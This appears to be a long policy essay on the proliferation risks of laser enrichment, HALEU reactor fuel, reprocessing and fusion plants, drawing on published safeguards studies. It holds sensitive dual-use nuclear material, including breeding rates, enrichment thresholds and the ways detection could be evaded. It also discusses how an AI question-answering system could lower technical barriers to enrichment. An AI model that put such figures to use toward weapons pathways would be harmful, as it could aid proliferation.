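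The case for building the plant is stronger than it was when Cohen made her $2 estimate. According to NTI, American reactors now use about 13 million SWU a year and domestic plants supply about 4.8 million. Russia has about 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and Western companies have been trying to do without Russian enrichment since the invasion of Ukraine. Cohen weighed cheaper electricity against proliferation, whereas supporters of the Paducah plant mostly cite security of supply.

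### Why lasers worry safeguards experts

The best-known estimate of how large a hidden laser enrichment plant might be comes from Ryan Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (*Science & Global Security*, 2016). Snyder modelled a plant that would make roughly 30 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year and fit in a space smaller than a basketball court.

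SILEX's design is secret, so Snyder modelled a mechanism it may use. He assumed an ideal arrangement of the enrichment stages and calculated the minimum performance the lasers would need. Real plants fall short of the ideal, so his figure is better read as what a well-run plant might achieve if the physics works as modelled. In *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), the journal's editors called the assessment preliminary and asked for a formal public one using real design information. After the 2025 demonstration, *SILEX*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, still called for one.

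The NRC's comparison suggests that a laser plant takes up a third to a half less space than a centrifuge plant of comparable capacity. The small footprint is the most quoted worry about laser enrichment, but the usual comparison is between plants of very different output. It sets a laser plant sized for one bomb a year against commercial centrifuge plants that supply a fleet of reactors, often cover tens of thousands of square metres and show up in satellite images. A centrifuge plant with Snyder's output would also be small.

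Low power use would make a laser enrichment plant little harder to detect than a centrifuge plant, because centrifuges already use little power. In 2010 Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told APS that the two older methods, diffusion and centrifuges, were easy to detect because they used so much energy. That was true of diffusion, but a modern centrifuge plant would need only about 300,000 kilowatt-hours for 6,000 SWU, roughly what thirty American homes use in a year. A beginner's centrifuges would be less efficient, but investigators still could not count on electricity use to reveal them. The NRC expected GLE's energy use to match that of a centrifuge plant, and Wald also expects only a modest improvement.

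Each stage of an enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so the gas has to go through many stages in turn. GLE says its process needs fewer. If so, a state that openly broke its commitments could reach weapons grade sooner, leaving other governments less time to react. GLE's claim rests mostly on what it has chosen to publish, and CSIS notes that there has been little independent verification.

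Centrifuge programmes need special steels and carbon-fibre rotors, which exporting countries control tightly. A laser programme needs high-power lasers and precision optics, and CSIS worries that a government could buy these ordinary commercial goods through front companies. The National Interest reports a counter-argument that much SILEX equipment may be custom-made, so ordering it would raise suspicion. Some parts of a plant could be ordinary commercial goods and others custom-made. A covert SILEX plant would also need uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, and inspectors already monitor its supply.

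In a report on laser safeguards, the IAEA described its experience as "very limited" because no declared laser plant was operating under its safeguards. It also warned that its guidelines were going out of date and that it lacked staff who knew the technology. The National Interest reported in 2013 that the United States had left GLE's laser development areas off the list of sites it offered for inspection. The agency's inspectors know what a centrifuge hall looks like and which parts to ask about, but a laser plant could look like an ordinary industrial building.

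The IAEA's inexperience with laser enrichment seems to merit the most attention, and governments could act on it now. If the United States offered the Paducah plant for inspection, the IAEA could learn from a working laser plant. CSIS wants developers to share design information early and accept frequent inspections. NTI suggests requiring states to declare more of their laser work to the agency.

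### Difficulty, and the centrifuge alternative

One reply to these worries is that laser enrichment is very difficult. The expert who read GLE's private assessment reported that it found the greatest barrier to the spread of SILEX to be its difficulty compared with centrifuge enrichment. GLE had an interest in saying so, but the history supports it. More than twenty countries tried laser enrichment, and most gave up. SILEX took from the 1990s to 2025 to reach a large-scale demonstration, even with rich companies behind it. Wald, who favours the technology, still calls laser separation "commercially unproven".

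Another reply is that a government wanting a bomb has an easier option. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). The tools that centrifuges require were state of the art in the 1950s and are commonplace now.

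Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions. Most countries that could have gone on to build weapons chose not to. He concludes that governments should do more to address the security fears and desire for status that make states want the bomb.

Slakey, by contrast, told APS that nearly every enrichment technology had been stolen at some point. The members of Congress who backed his petition cited A. Q. Khan, whose network spread centrifuge technology after a theft from Urenco's plant in the Netherlands. Some states stole or bought centrifuge technology, probably because a ready-made design saves years even when a state could develop its own. Kemp's evidence shows that export controls can't stop a determined state with competent engineers,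 but they may still delay it.

### How much risk lasers add

Lasers are a poor choice today for a government starting from nothing, because most teams that tried them gave up, while fourteen countries have mastered the gas centrifuge. Doubts about the commercial viability of laser enrichment are less reassuring than the technical doubts, because a weapons programme does not have to sell its uranium at a profit.

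Laser enrichment offers more to a country that already has nuclear engineers and a laser industry and expects inspectors to look for centrifuges. CSIS gives Iran as an example, and considers the barriers prohibitive for terrorist groups. A country like Iran might accept a harder method if it were less likely to be caught. Kemp's argument does not cover this case, because he shows that states can build centrifuges but not whether they can hide them.

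GLE's success could also encourage others by showing that the method works, though this effect is hard to measure. Iran's interest in laser enrichment predates the Paducah plant by decades, so GLE did not prompt it, but GLE's success might make Iran more willing to continue. The engineering details remain secret. If they leaked, the method's technical difficulty would be less of a barrier than it is now.

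A superintelligent question-answering system would raise the same problem even without a leak. Technical difficulty mostly keeps laser enrichment from spreading, and such a system would be good at solving technical problems. It could do less for a would-be centrifuge builder, whose remaining obstacles, if Kemp is right, are largely political and bureaucratic. An answer about lasers could therefore contribute more than one about centrifuges, even though centrifuges are currently the more likely route to a bomb. This gives some support to Bostrom's advice against working on laser separation at all.

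### Other isotopes

A blanket refusal to work on laser separation would also hinder useful work on elements other than uranium. Doctors could use copper-64, made from the rare isotope nickel-64, for scans and cancer treatment. Calcium-48 helps in diagnosing osteoporosis, and chip makers can use isotopically purified silicon. When Raizen wrote in 2012, the only general method of separating such isotopes was more than eighty years old and in use only in Russia.

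Raizen was developing a laser method for medical isotopes and argued that it would reduce proliferation. Hospitals rely on technetium-99m for imaging, and at the time producers made it by irradiating weapons-grade uranium. His method could supply molybdenum-100 as an alternative starting material. Slakey thought the same technique might be able to enrich uranium. Raizen doubted this because the method needs atoms with a fairly simple structure, while uranium's is very complex, and because each element needs its own lasers. If he is right, someone answering questions could help with calcium or nickel while revealing little about uranium. Lithium needs more care because separated lithium has weapons uses.

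Some companies, such as the South African firm ASP Isotopes, are developing lasers to separate the isotopes of both uranium and other elements. ASP Isotopes has an agreement with TerraPower, an American company whose planned reactor will run on HALEU.

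## Advanced fission reactors and their fuel

TerraPower's reactor is one of many new designs that need HALEU. Advanced reactors differ from today's water-cooled power reactors in their coolant, size or fuel. Developers hope these reactors will supply heat hot enough for industry to use directly and have safety systems that work without electricity. The changes also affect how well inspectors can track the nuclear material.

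### What inspectors can count

Accounting for nuclear material is fairly simple at a conventional power reactor. Fuel arrives in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods about four metres long, and each assembly has its own serial number. The operator has to shut the reactor down and take off its lid to change the fuel, usually every year or two. Between refuellings, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. If the number of assemblies matches the records and nobody has taken one apart, no material is missing.

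High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) near 20 percent enrichment is much closer to weapons grade than ordinary fuel. IAEA safeguards nevertheless put all uranium below 20 percent in one class, so a kilogram of uranium-235 counts equally towards a significant quantity in either fuel. According to World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, the agency estimates that a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn uranium below 20 percent into the metal parts of a weapon, and 1 to 3 months for anything above. The association speaks for the industry, but it accepts that a state starting from HALEU would need less time and a smaller plant than one starting from ordinary fuel, and that inspectors might not find such a plant. The IAEA could respond within its existing rules, which allow more inspection at sites with more material or higher enrichment.

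The quantity of HALEU also matters. Research reactors have used it for decades, but each holds little of it. A power reactor would hold far more, and a fleet would need fuel factories and regular shipments. Small reactors also spread the same generating capacity over more sites, which the National Academies committee expects to increase the burden on inspectors.

Whether inspectors can count a reactor's fuel depends on the fuel's form. Several designs use TRISO fuel, tiny grains of uranium inside layers of carbon and ceramic. In a pebble-bed reactor, the grains sit inside balls a little smaller than a tennis ball, and a core can hold hundreds of thousands of them, all nearly identical. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the hot liquid that carries away the heat, so there are no separate pieces to count. Inspectors have to estimate the amount of fuel from the volume of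 salt and its uranium concentration, and both measurements have errors. The committee found material in both reactor types harder to account for, and harder to monitor with cameras and seals, than stationary solid fuel.

Pebble-bed reactors refuel while running. Operators feed pebbles in at the top as others drop out at the bottom, so inspectors never have an open core to check. They instead need instruments that record every pebble entering and leaving, and a gap in that record is hard to fill afterwards.

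With a sealed core that runs for many years without refuelling, inspectors have one object to watch and one seal to check, but they cannot look inside until the end of the core's life. If the seal breaks, they need another way to confirm that the fuel is still there.

Breeder reactors turn uranium-238 into plutonium faster than they use up their fuel. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies in a breeder, but they have to calculate the plutonium inside from the reactor's operating history and check the result with radiation measurements. This is true of any reactor, but a breeder's operator intends to take the plutonium out and use it. Some designs breed uranium-233 from thorium instead, and the committee warned that safeguards designed for uranium and plutonium do not suit them.

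A few developers want to reprocess spent fuel beside the reactor. This removes one opportunity for theft, because the fuel is not shipped, but every site that does it turns fuel assemblies that can be counted into liquids and powders that are harder to account for.

### Who will have HALEU

Most of the HALEU risks are still in the future because hardly any of the reactors exist. *Nuclear Fuel* (August 2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which enrichment companies will not build plants without customers and investors will not fund reactors without a source of fuel.

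Estimates of demand vary widely. In 2021 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobby group, surveyed developers and estimated that they would need 125 tonnes in total by 2025 and 700 tonnes by 2030, but no advanced reactor was operating commercially in 2025. In 2024 the Department of Energy estimated demand at 50 tonnes a year by 2035 and about 500 a year by 2050. GAO found that some people in the field doubted the larger figures, because nobody knows how many designs will succeed.

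Supply is much smaller. The department expects to have about 21.2 tonnes for demonstration reactors by the end of 2028 and 23.4 tonnes by the end of 2030, a thirtieth of what the lobby group forecast. Most of it comes from diluting surplus highly enriched uranium. Fifteen companies asked for some, eight received conditional promises, and officials expect even those eight to want more than the department has. The only new American production has come from 16 centrifuges that the company Centrus runs in Ohio. They made about 1.2 tonnes by mid-2026 under contracts worth about $475 million. That is about $400 a gram, including the cost of building and testing the machines.

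In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to Centrus and a newer company, General Matter, to build HALEU capacity. It had previously planned to buy the fuel and resell it. GAO criticised the department for changing course without documenting any economic analysis of whether the money would create a lasting industry.

The shortage is also spreading production to more countries. Only Russia and China can now make HALEU at scale, and the United States has banned Russian enriched uranium. Urenco is building a HALEU plant in Britain, due to start by 2031. TerraPower told GAO that it had turned to a South African supplier because it doubted the department could deliver in time. In October 2026 a subsidiary of the laser developer ASP Isotopes agreed to a joint venture with South Africa's state nuclear corporation to produce HALEU. South Africa has had a good record since it gave up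 its nuclear weapons around 1990, but the National Academies committee had listed a growing number of producing states among its concerns.

### Whether HALEU is itself a weapons material

Experts agree that starting from HALEU would reduce the work needed to enrich uranium for a weapon, but they disagree about whether HALEU could be used in a weapon without further enrichment.

When the United States began exporting research reactors in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for advice on their fuel. The laboratory concluded that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent was unsuitable for weapons in any amount, and that uranium between 10 and 20 percent was a concern if a country had enough of it. Exporters could therefore ship fuel up to 20 percent as long as each country's total stayed under a cap. IPFM's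 *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a post from an international group of arms-control scientists, recounts how governments then dropped the cap but kept the 20 percent line as the IAEA's boundary. During the Cold War the superpowers ignored even that line and sent weapons-grade reactor fuel to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. The 20 percent limit returned for new exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

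In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science* in June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued that the old cap had been right. Kemp, who also worked on the centrifuge study, wrote the article with a group that included Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists and Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb. They estimated that HALEU above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that a single power reactor might contain enough for one. They thought earlier regulators had overlooked this because only research reactors used HALEU, and because an industry panel advising the commission expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a far better bomb material.

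"The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium" (Science, 2024) recommends that Congress order a new study by weapons-laboratory experts, with an independent review, because the Department of Energy was spending heavily to promote this fuel, known as HALEU. Based on the information then available, it advises keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12 percent enrichment. If developers use anything higher, it says, large stocks should be guarded like weapons-usable uranium. Without such rules, it warns, countries with HALEU reactors would be only days from a bomb.

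The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that September. It said research reactors had used HALEU for sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also said Kemp's group had offered nothing new to justify changing policy, had proposed the result of their review in advance, and wanted the United States to act alone on an internationally agreed threshold. The society called the "days" claim inflammatory and unsupported, and thought it would be impossible to make a weapon from some advanced fuels.

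The sixty-year record is reassuring about research reactors but is weak evidence about far larger stocks. The society accused Kemp's group of calling any material weapons-usable if it could sustain an explosive chain reaction at all, but the group had set its threshold well above that point, on grounds of practicality. The society also asked why people with security clearances would discuss such a thing publicly if it were true. J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons theory at Los Alamos, had discussed it before Congress in 1984. But the society was right that the article did not support the claim of "days", since the time needed depends on how prepared a country is as well as on what fuel it has.

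Cosgrove and Read (2024) had made a more technical criticism in August, in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They argued that the simple formula behind the estimate dates from the Manhattan Project and probably does not apply to HALEU. The formula would also predict a large explosion from 6 percent fuel, which Kemp's group itself considered impractical. Cosgrove and Read also thought Mark's testimony had been more cautious than the article implied. He had said it was "possible on paper to imagine" such a device at 10 percent, but that the penalties were "quite tremendous". They conceded that nobody could measure the difficulty without classified information, a limit that also applies to their own calculations.

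Cosgrove and Read make a stronger case about cost. Kemp's group had written that many reactors could go ahead under a 10 to 12 percent enrichment limit with modest economic consequences, citing a workshop report on microreactors, very small units that are a minor part of the field. Cosgrove and Read expected larger TRISO reactors to work with uranium enriched below 10 percent, but smaller ones to become unviable. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons, need uranium enriched above 12 percent for basic physical reasons. Under the proposed limit they would have to be abandoned or run on plutonium, and it is hard to see how that would help nonproliferation.

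### The missing study

All sides wanted someone with access to classified information to examine the question. In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, wrote to *Science* that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies report. In the letter, also published as NNSA (2025), she noted that the risk depends on the reactor type and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. She added that the agency and its laboratories had already evaluated HALEU, but that most of that work was classified.

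The argument continued for a few weeks. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports that the society's president repeated in *Science* that any new threshold should come through the IAEA. Kemp, Lyman and Frank von Hippel answered that security is each country's responsibility, and that the existing standards came from a time when HALEU was scarce. Hruby's term ended with the change of administration that month. IPFM, which von Hippel co-founded, heard that the study was still expected to go ahead.

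By late 2026 there was no public sign of a National Academies committee or report on HALEU, though that does not rule out classified work. The Academies did schedule a webinar for October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, on whether AI could help designers consider safeguards earlier, but a panel discussion cannot settle whether HALEU could be used in a weapon. Meanwhile, NNSA's role has grown more awkward because its nonproliferation office also helps supply HALEU to industry. The office's newsletter, *DNN Sentinel* (2026), lists diluting surplus uranium into HALEU among the ways the office helps to "accelerate" American nuclear companies.

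Security rules sort nuclear material into three categories. Guards must be able to prevent theft of Category I material, while for Category II the aim is to detect theft early. Under American and international rules, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is never Category I, however much a site holds. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) used public information and computer codes to propose a quantity above which it would be. He noted that published reports from American laboratories call direct weapons use of HALEU impractical but not impossible.

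This seems a better first step than an enrichment limit. It would make HALEU more expensive to handle, but it would not rule out any reactor and could be reversed after a later study. Guards protect against thieves, but not against a government that decides to use its own fuel for weapons. To address that risk, the IAEA would need to treat HALEU differently in its safeguards, whose classes lack the dividing line at 10 percent that its security guidance already has.

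A single rule for all HALEU may also be too crude. Forsberg and Kadak (2025), in *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*, claim that reactors using TRISO fuel in graphite carry significantly lower proliferation risks than other types, even at 15 to 20 percent enrichment. If they are right, the form of the fuel could matter as much as its enrichment. A review would be the obvious way to test the claim, but nobody has published one.

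### Reprocessing and pyroprocessing

Running reactors on plutonium usually involves reprocessing spent fuel, and both sides of the HALEU dispute accept that the plutonium this separates is dangerous. The United States has exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, and Cosgrove and Read cite that test as evidence that the world already tolerates a better-proven risk than HALEU.

Conventional reprocessing uses acids and solvents and produces plutonium in a fairly pure form. Pyroprocessing uses molten salt and electric current instead. Its supporters argue that it is more proliferation-resistant because the plutonium stays mixed with other heavy elements and is harder to handle. They add that a compact plant beside the reactor would avoid transporting plutonium.

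The National Academies committee's warning about reprocessing covers any fuel cycle that separates potentially weapons-usable material. The committee added that materials other than the traditional three (plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium) might also be usable, which weakens supporters' argument that keeping the material mixed makes it harder to use in weapons. That argument is stronger for thieves, who would have to carry the mixture away and purify it, than for a government that owned the plant and employed chemists who could do the purification.

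Separated plutonium is also harder to account for than spent fuel left in its assemblies, which inspectors only have to count. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure its throughput to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not tell from the records alone whether enough plutonium for ten bombs was missing. Better instruments reduce the uncertainty, and cameras and frequent visits help, but a large plant would need extremely precise measurements to bring it below one significant quantity.

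American policy has moved towards recycling. An executive order of May 2025, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base*, largely halted a programme to dilute surplus weapons plutonium for burial and directed the Department of Energy to make the plutonium available to companies as fuel for advanced reactors. In January 2026 the department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", where companies could enrich uranium, make fuel and recycle it. Utah, South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington showed interest. The department's Savannah River Site also received approval in 2026 to resume recovering uranium from used fuel, which could yield up to 22.8 tonnes of HALEU. That is almost as much as the department expects to have in total by 2030, so the HALEU shortage has become a reason to reprocess.

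In April 2026 the Energy Innovation Reform Project, a Virginia think tank, urged the White House to formally endorse recycling spent nuclear fuel and to guarantee financing for commercial plants. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Recycling Has Reached a Prime Moment* summarises its argument that the old objections about cost, waste and proliferation have all weakened. One of the report's three authors directs fuel-cycle technology at the reactor company Oklo and is designing its recycling plant in Tennessee, so she knows the technology well but has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The last comparable federal effort collapsed in 2009, after cheap uranium had made recycling hard to justify for decades.

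Security rules for reprocessing plants are also unfinished. *Regulatory Considerations for Domestic Reprocessing Facility Physical Security* (2025) proposed categories for the material in these plants but left open how protection against theft would fit with protection against sabotage. Regulators may also need to revisit the radiation level above which they treat spent fuel as self-protecting.

The United States already has nuclear weapons, so a plant there would not create a new nuclear-armed state. The committee worried about theft within the country, and it saw American plants as places where the IAEA could practise inspections. It recommended that the government open its advanced reactors to IAEA inspectors, especially reactor types new to them, and that developers share design information early.

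### Better reactors and better fuel cycles

An answerer that designed a better reactor would usually reveal little about weapons. Most of what makes a reactor good, such as cheap construction, corrosion-resistant metal and cooling that works in a blackout, does not help anyone obtain fissile material. The danger comes from the fuel the reactor needs and the material it produces. A design that ran on uranium enriched to 19.75 percent would create demand for this high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) in every country that bought it. Because reactors need licences, governments can learn of such a design before it is built, and they can refuse it or demand a version that is easier to inspect.

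The answerer could also treat proliferation as part of the engineering problem. If asked for a small TRISO reactor that runs on uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, it might find an arrangement that loses fewer neutrons, which would reduce the need for HALEU. It could not do the same for fast reactors if their fuel requirement comes from basic physics, but it could look for other ways to reach the high temperatures that make them attractive.

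A better fuel cycle is more dangerous to share because it makes it easier to separate plutonium, the step that holds back a bomb-maker. Suppose someone explained how to reprocess spent fuel cheaply in a small building. A civilian plant using the method might have excellent cameras and keep its plutonium mixed with other elements, but somebody with only the explanation could leave out the cameras and carry the separation further. Conventional reprocessing has been in the open literature since the 1950s, so explaining it again would add little. The added danger would come from the smaller, cheaper process that industry wants.

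Some fuel-cycle work does not have this dual-use problem. Better instruments for measuring plutonium in a salt or a solution would mainly help inspectors. A tougher fuel that is hard to take apart would also help, but explaining how to recycle it would bring the problem back.

Whether HALEU could be used in a weapon would be an awkward question to answer, because governments need to know whether the 20 percent enrichment limit is safe, but explaining how a HALEU weapon could work would reveal weapons information. Even confirming that one could work would reveal something, as would confirming that there is a shortcut around fissile material. Kemp's group proposed that cleared experts do the study and publish an unclassified summary for policymakers. An answerer could likewise recommend a threshold publicly and share the calculation only with people who already have access to the secrets.

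## Fusion energy research and nuclear weapons

A fission power station contains plutonium soon after it starts running, whereas a fusion power station would have no uranium or plutonium in its fuel or waste. It would get its energy by joining light nuclei, without a chain reaction. It would still overlap with weapons work because it would produce neutrons and use tritium, an ingredient of modern warheads. Fusion research that uses lasers to crush tiny fuel capsules also shares some physics with hydrogen bombs.

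### Neutrons that could make plutonium

Most planned fusion reactors would fuse deuterium with tritium. Each reaction releases one neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. Each fission releases two or three neutrons and about 200 million electronvolts, so a fusion reactor would produce about eleven neutrons for the same energy.

The neutrons enter a blanket, a thick layer around the reactor that captures their heat and contains lithium. When a neutron hits a nucleus of lithium-6, the lighter of lithium's two natural isotopes, the reaction produces tritium to replace the fuel. If someone put uranium-238 in the blanket, some neutrons would turn it into plutonium, as happens in a fission reactor. Thorium would yield uranium-233, which can also be used in weapons.

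Glaser and Goldston, in *Proliferation Risks of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (2012), considered three ways a government might use fusion to make weapons material. One was to build a hidden fusion device. The smallest suitable design they found would draw about 40 megawatts from the grid and, on optimistic assumptions, make 3.5 kilograms of plutonium a year, less than half a significant quantity. It would need heavy power lines, large buildings and a cooling plant, and the tritium it leaked would be detectable tens of kilometres away. By comparison, a hidden centrifuge plant could make a significant quantity of enriched uranium each year on less than half a megawatt. They judged a secret fusion plant not credible.

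In covert production, the government would secretly breed plutonium in a declared power station. To make one significant quantity (8 kilograms) a year, it would have to get two to three tonnes of uranium or thorium into the blanket unnoticed. Glaser and Goldston calculated that a radiation detector checking a litre of coolant would find the uranium within minutes, and a by-product of the thorium within seconds. A fusion plant needs almost no uranium, so inspectors would have no large legitimate stock to account for. These are calculations, and background radiation in a working plant could make the measurement harder. Goldston and Glaser's companion paper, *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants* (2012), suggested measuring that background at ITER, the international fusion experiment under construction in France.

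In breakout, the more serious case, the government would expel the inspectors and convert the plant openly. Once converted, a large plant could make about 20 kilograms of plutonium a week, or two and a half significant quantities. Glaser and Goldston estimated that the first significant quantity would take one to two months, mostly spent on converting and restarting the plant. A country with fission reactors could move faster because its spent fuel already contains plutonium, as North Korea's did. Other governments could stop a fusion plant by disabling its power supply or magnet refrigeration, both of which stand well away from the radioactive parts.

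### The case for export controls

Glaser and Goldston concluded that fusion poses a much lower proliferation risk than fission if inspectors have access. Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, accept most of the physics but think IAEA safeguards are unnecessary. Two of the six authors worked for Helion, an American fusion company that would be subject to whatever rules governments chose.

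Hua and colleagues argue that a fission reactor makes plutonium in normal operation, whereas a fusion plant would first have to be substantially modified. They therefore want to treat fusion equipment like other dual-use goods, with export licences that depend on the buyer. They also propose building controls into the machines, such as remote shutoff or components that wear out before anyone could breed a significant quantity of plutonium. As a precedent, they cite the remote locking of John Deere tractors that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine.

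Hua and colleagues' dismissal of covert production is less convincing than it looks. They describe hundreds of tonnes of uranium or thorium arriving at the plant, which nobody could miss, but Glaser and Goldston associated that quantity with breakout. Covert production needs only two or three tonnes. Hua and colleagues are right that existing instruments could detect this smaller amount too, but an independent body has to install them and read the results. They suggest that American regulators could require such instruments in a plant's licence, which works against a rogue company but does little against a government that controls its own regulator.

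Export controls have a similar gap because they do not apply to a country that builds its own plants. A buyer may also refuse a power station that a foreign supplier can switch off. The controls would work best in the early decades, when few countries could supply a fusion plant.

### Compact plants with molten-salt blankets

The risk also depends on the reactor design. In *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding*, Ball, Peterson and colleagues (2024) studied breakout at an ARC-class plant, a compact design with very strong magnets and a molten salt blanket. The group worked at MIT, where the design originated, and included Scott Kemp, who had studied the history of centrifuge programmes.

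Uranium and thorium dissolve in this salt but hardly dissolve in the liquid mixture of lead and lithium that Glaser and Goldston's plant used. Ball and colleagues simulated a 500-megawatt plant and found that it could breed a significant quantity in less than six months of full-power running with every amount of uranium or thorium they tried, and in a month or two with the larger amounts. The plutonium was purer than weapons grade. The extra heat from fission was at most about 15 percent of the plant's fusion power, and an operator could offset it by turning the plant down.

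Their estimate covers only breeding time, in a simplified blanket at constant full power. It leaves out the time needed to convert the plant and recover the plutonium. Glaser and Goldston's estimate of one to two months includes conversion, so the two are not directly comparable.

Ball and colleagues also found that raising the share of lithium-6 in the lithium from the natural 7.5 percent to 90 percent made the breeding of fissile material about ten times slower, because lithium-6 absorbs neutrons before uranium can. Designers already consider enriched lithium because it produces more tritium. But lithium-6 is a fuel for thermonuclear weapons, and governments control its export. Making fusion plants safer this way would require more factories that separate lithium isotopes.

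The studies differ most on how governments could respond after discovering that a fusion plant is making weapons material. Ball and colleagues think a military strike on a running plant could release a great deal of radioactivity, which might leave other governments with only political options. Glaser and Goldston would instead disable the plant's power and cooling systems. The two claims are compatible, since the first concerns a strike on the reactor itself, but power and cooling systems can be repaired, so disabling them might delay production by only some months. Governments would also have to agree to act in time. Ball and colleagues point out that the IAEA began formally investigating Iran in 2002, and the first United Nations resolution finding it in noncompliance came more than four years later.

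The beryllium in a fusion plant's molten salt blanket can contain traces of natural uranium, so even a plant run for peaceful purposes would make a little plutonium. Inspectors therefore could not treat every trace of uranium as proof of cheating. If the beryllium contained 100 parts per million of uranium, the blanket would hold about a kilogram of plutonium after five years. At this rate, one plant would need decades to make a significant quantity, and purer beryllium would reduce the problem.

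### Watching for antineutrinos

Sampling a blanket requires access to pipes and coolant. In *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025) asked whether a detector outside the reactor could reveal covert production instead. *Physical Review Applied* published the study in June 2026, according to Hanks in the science news site The Debrief.

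Breeding plutonium from uranium with fusion neutrons also causes some of the uranium to fission. The fragments are radioactive and emit antineutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through shielding almost unhindered. Glaser and colleagues modelled a 1,500-megawatt plant that secretly makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium in a month. Fission adds 60 to 85 megawatts, which the cooling system could probably absorb, and tritium production falls by only about 1 percent, so the plant's ordinary operation would show little sign of the plutonium production.

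The proposed detector is a tonne of plastic 25 metres from the reactor. Very occasionally, an antineutrino hits a hydrogen nucleus in the plastic and produces a positron and a neutron, whose signals arrive close together in space and time. The detector uses this pairing to reject most other radiation. The reaction needs an antineutrino of at least 1.8 million electronvolts, and most of the radioactive material that a fusion plant makes in normal operation emits either lower-energy antineutrinos or ordinary neutrinos, neither of which the detector can register. Cosmic rays and isotopes made in the blanket still produce some background, but the calculated signal after 30 days was well above this background and had a different energy spectrum.

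Slower production is harder to detect because the signal shrinks while the background stays the same. If the detector registered no fission, that result alone could rule out production of a significant quantity for about eight months at a molten-salt plant and for more than four years at a lead-lithium plant. After that, inspectors would need other evidence as well. The shorter period applies to the salt blanket, the same general type that worried Ball and colleagues.

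Nobody has tested an antineutrino detector at a fusion power plant, because no such plant exists. Glaser and colleagues had to calculate the antineutrino output for the relevant kind of fission because nobody has measured it, and they assumed several metres of shielding against the plant's own neutrons. Thorium would give a weaker signal than uranium. The method also requires the government to let the detector in and leave it running. It could expose covert production, but in an open breakout other governments would learn nothing new from it.

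### Tritium

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly any exists in nature, so a fusion plant would keep a reserve of the tritium it makes to start up later plants. Glaser and Goldston put this reserve at 5 to 10 kilograms.

Warhead designers use tritium to boost fission weapons. A small amount of deuterium and tritium gas fuses during the explosion and releases neutrons that cause more fission, so a weapon can produce a larger explosion from the same fissile material or the same explosion from less. Tritium therefore matters for vertical proliferation, but a country without fissile material cannot make a bomb from it.

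Hua et al. agree with Goldston and Glaser that a country able to make plutonium in a reactor could also make tritium there with little disruption. The United States produces tritium for its warheads in a civilian power reactor in Tennessee. A fusion plant would therefore add little to an established weapons programme. It would add more for a country that broke out with both fission and fusion plants, because that country would already have a stock of tritium when its first weapons were ready.

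Experts disagree about how much tritium a fusion plant would have to spare. In *Analyzing the Nuclear Weapons Proliferation Risk Posed by a Mature Fusion Technology and Economy*, Diesendorf and colleagues (2023) suggest that a plant producing 10 percent more tritium than it burns could have about 10 kilograms a year left over. At their price of $30 million a kilogram, owners would have a strong reason to make as much as they could. Ball and colleagues cite fuel-cycle models in which plants have little excess, so diverting much tritium would leave them short of fuel. Early plants will probably be closer to these models, because losses in a new fuel cycle are likely to be high.

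Small diversions of tritium would be difficult to detect. The large fusion plant that Glaser and Goldston modelled would burn roughly 400 grams a day. If its operator could measure the flow only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would reach about 1.5 kilograms a year. Reprocessing plants have the same accounting problem with plutonium.

Tritium does not count as nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so IAEA inspectors do not track it. The Additional Protocol does not cover it either. Tritium is on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, and the United States controls exports of tritium and the equipment for making it. Goldston and Glaser thought that bringing tritium under the treaty would require substantial changes and that a separate agreement might work better.

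### Inertial fusion and laboratory ignition

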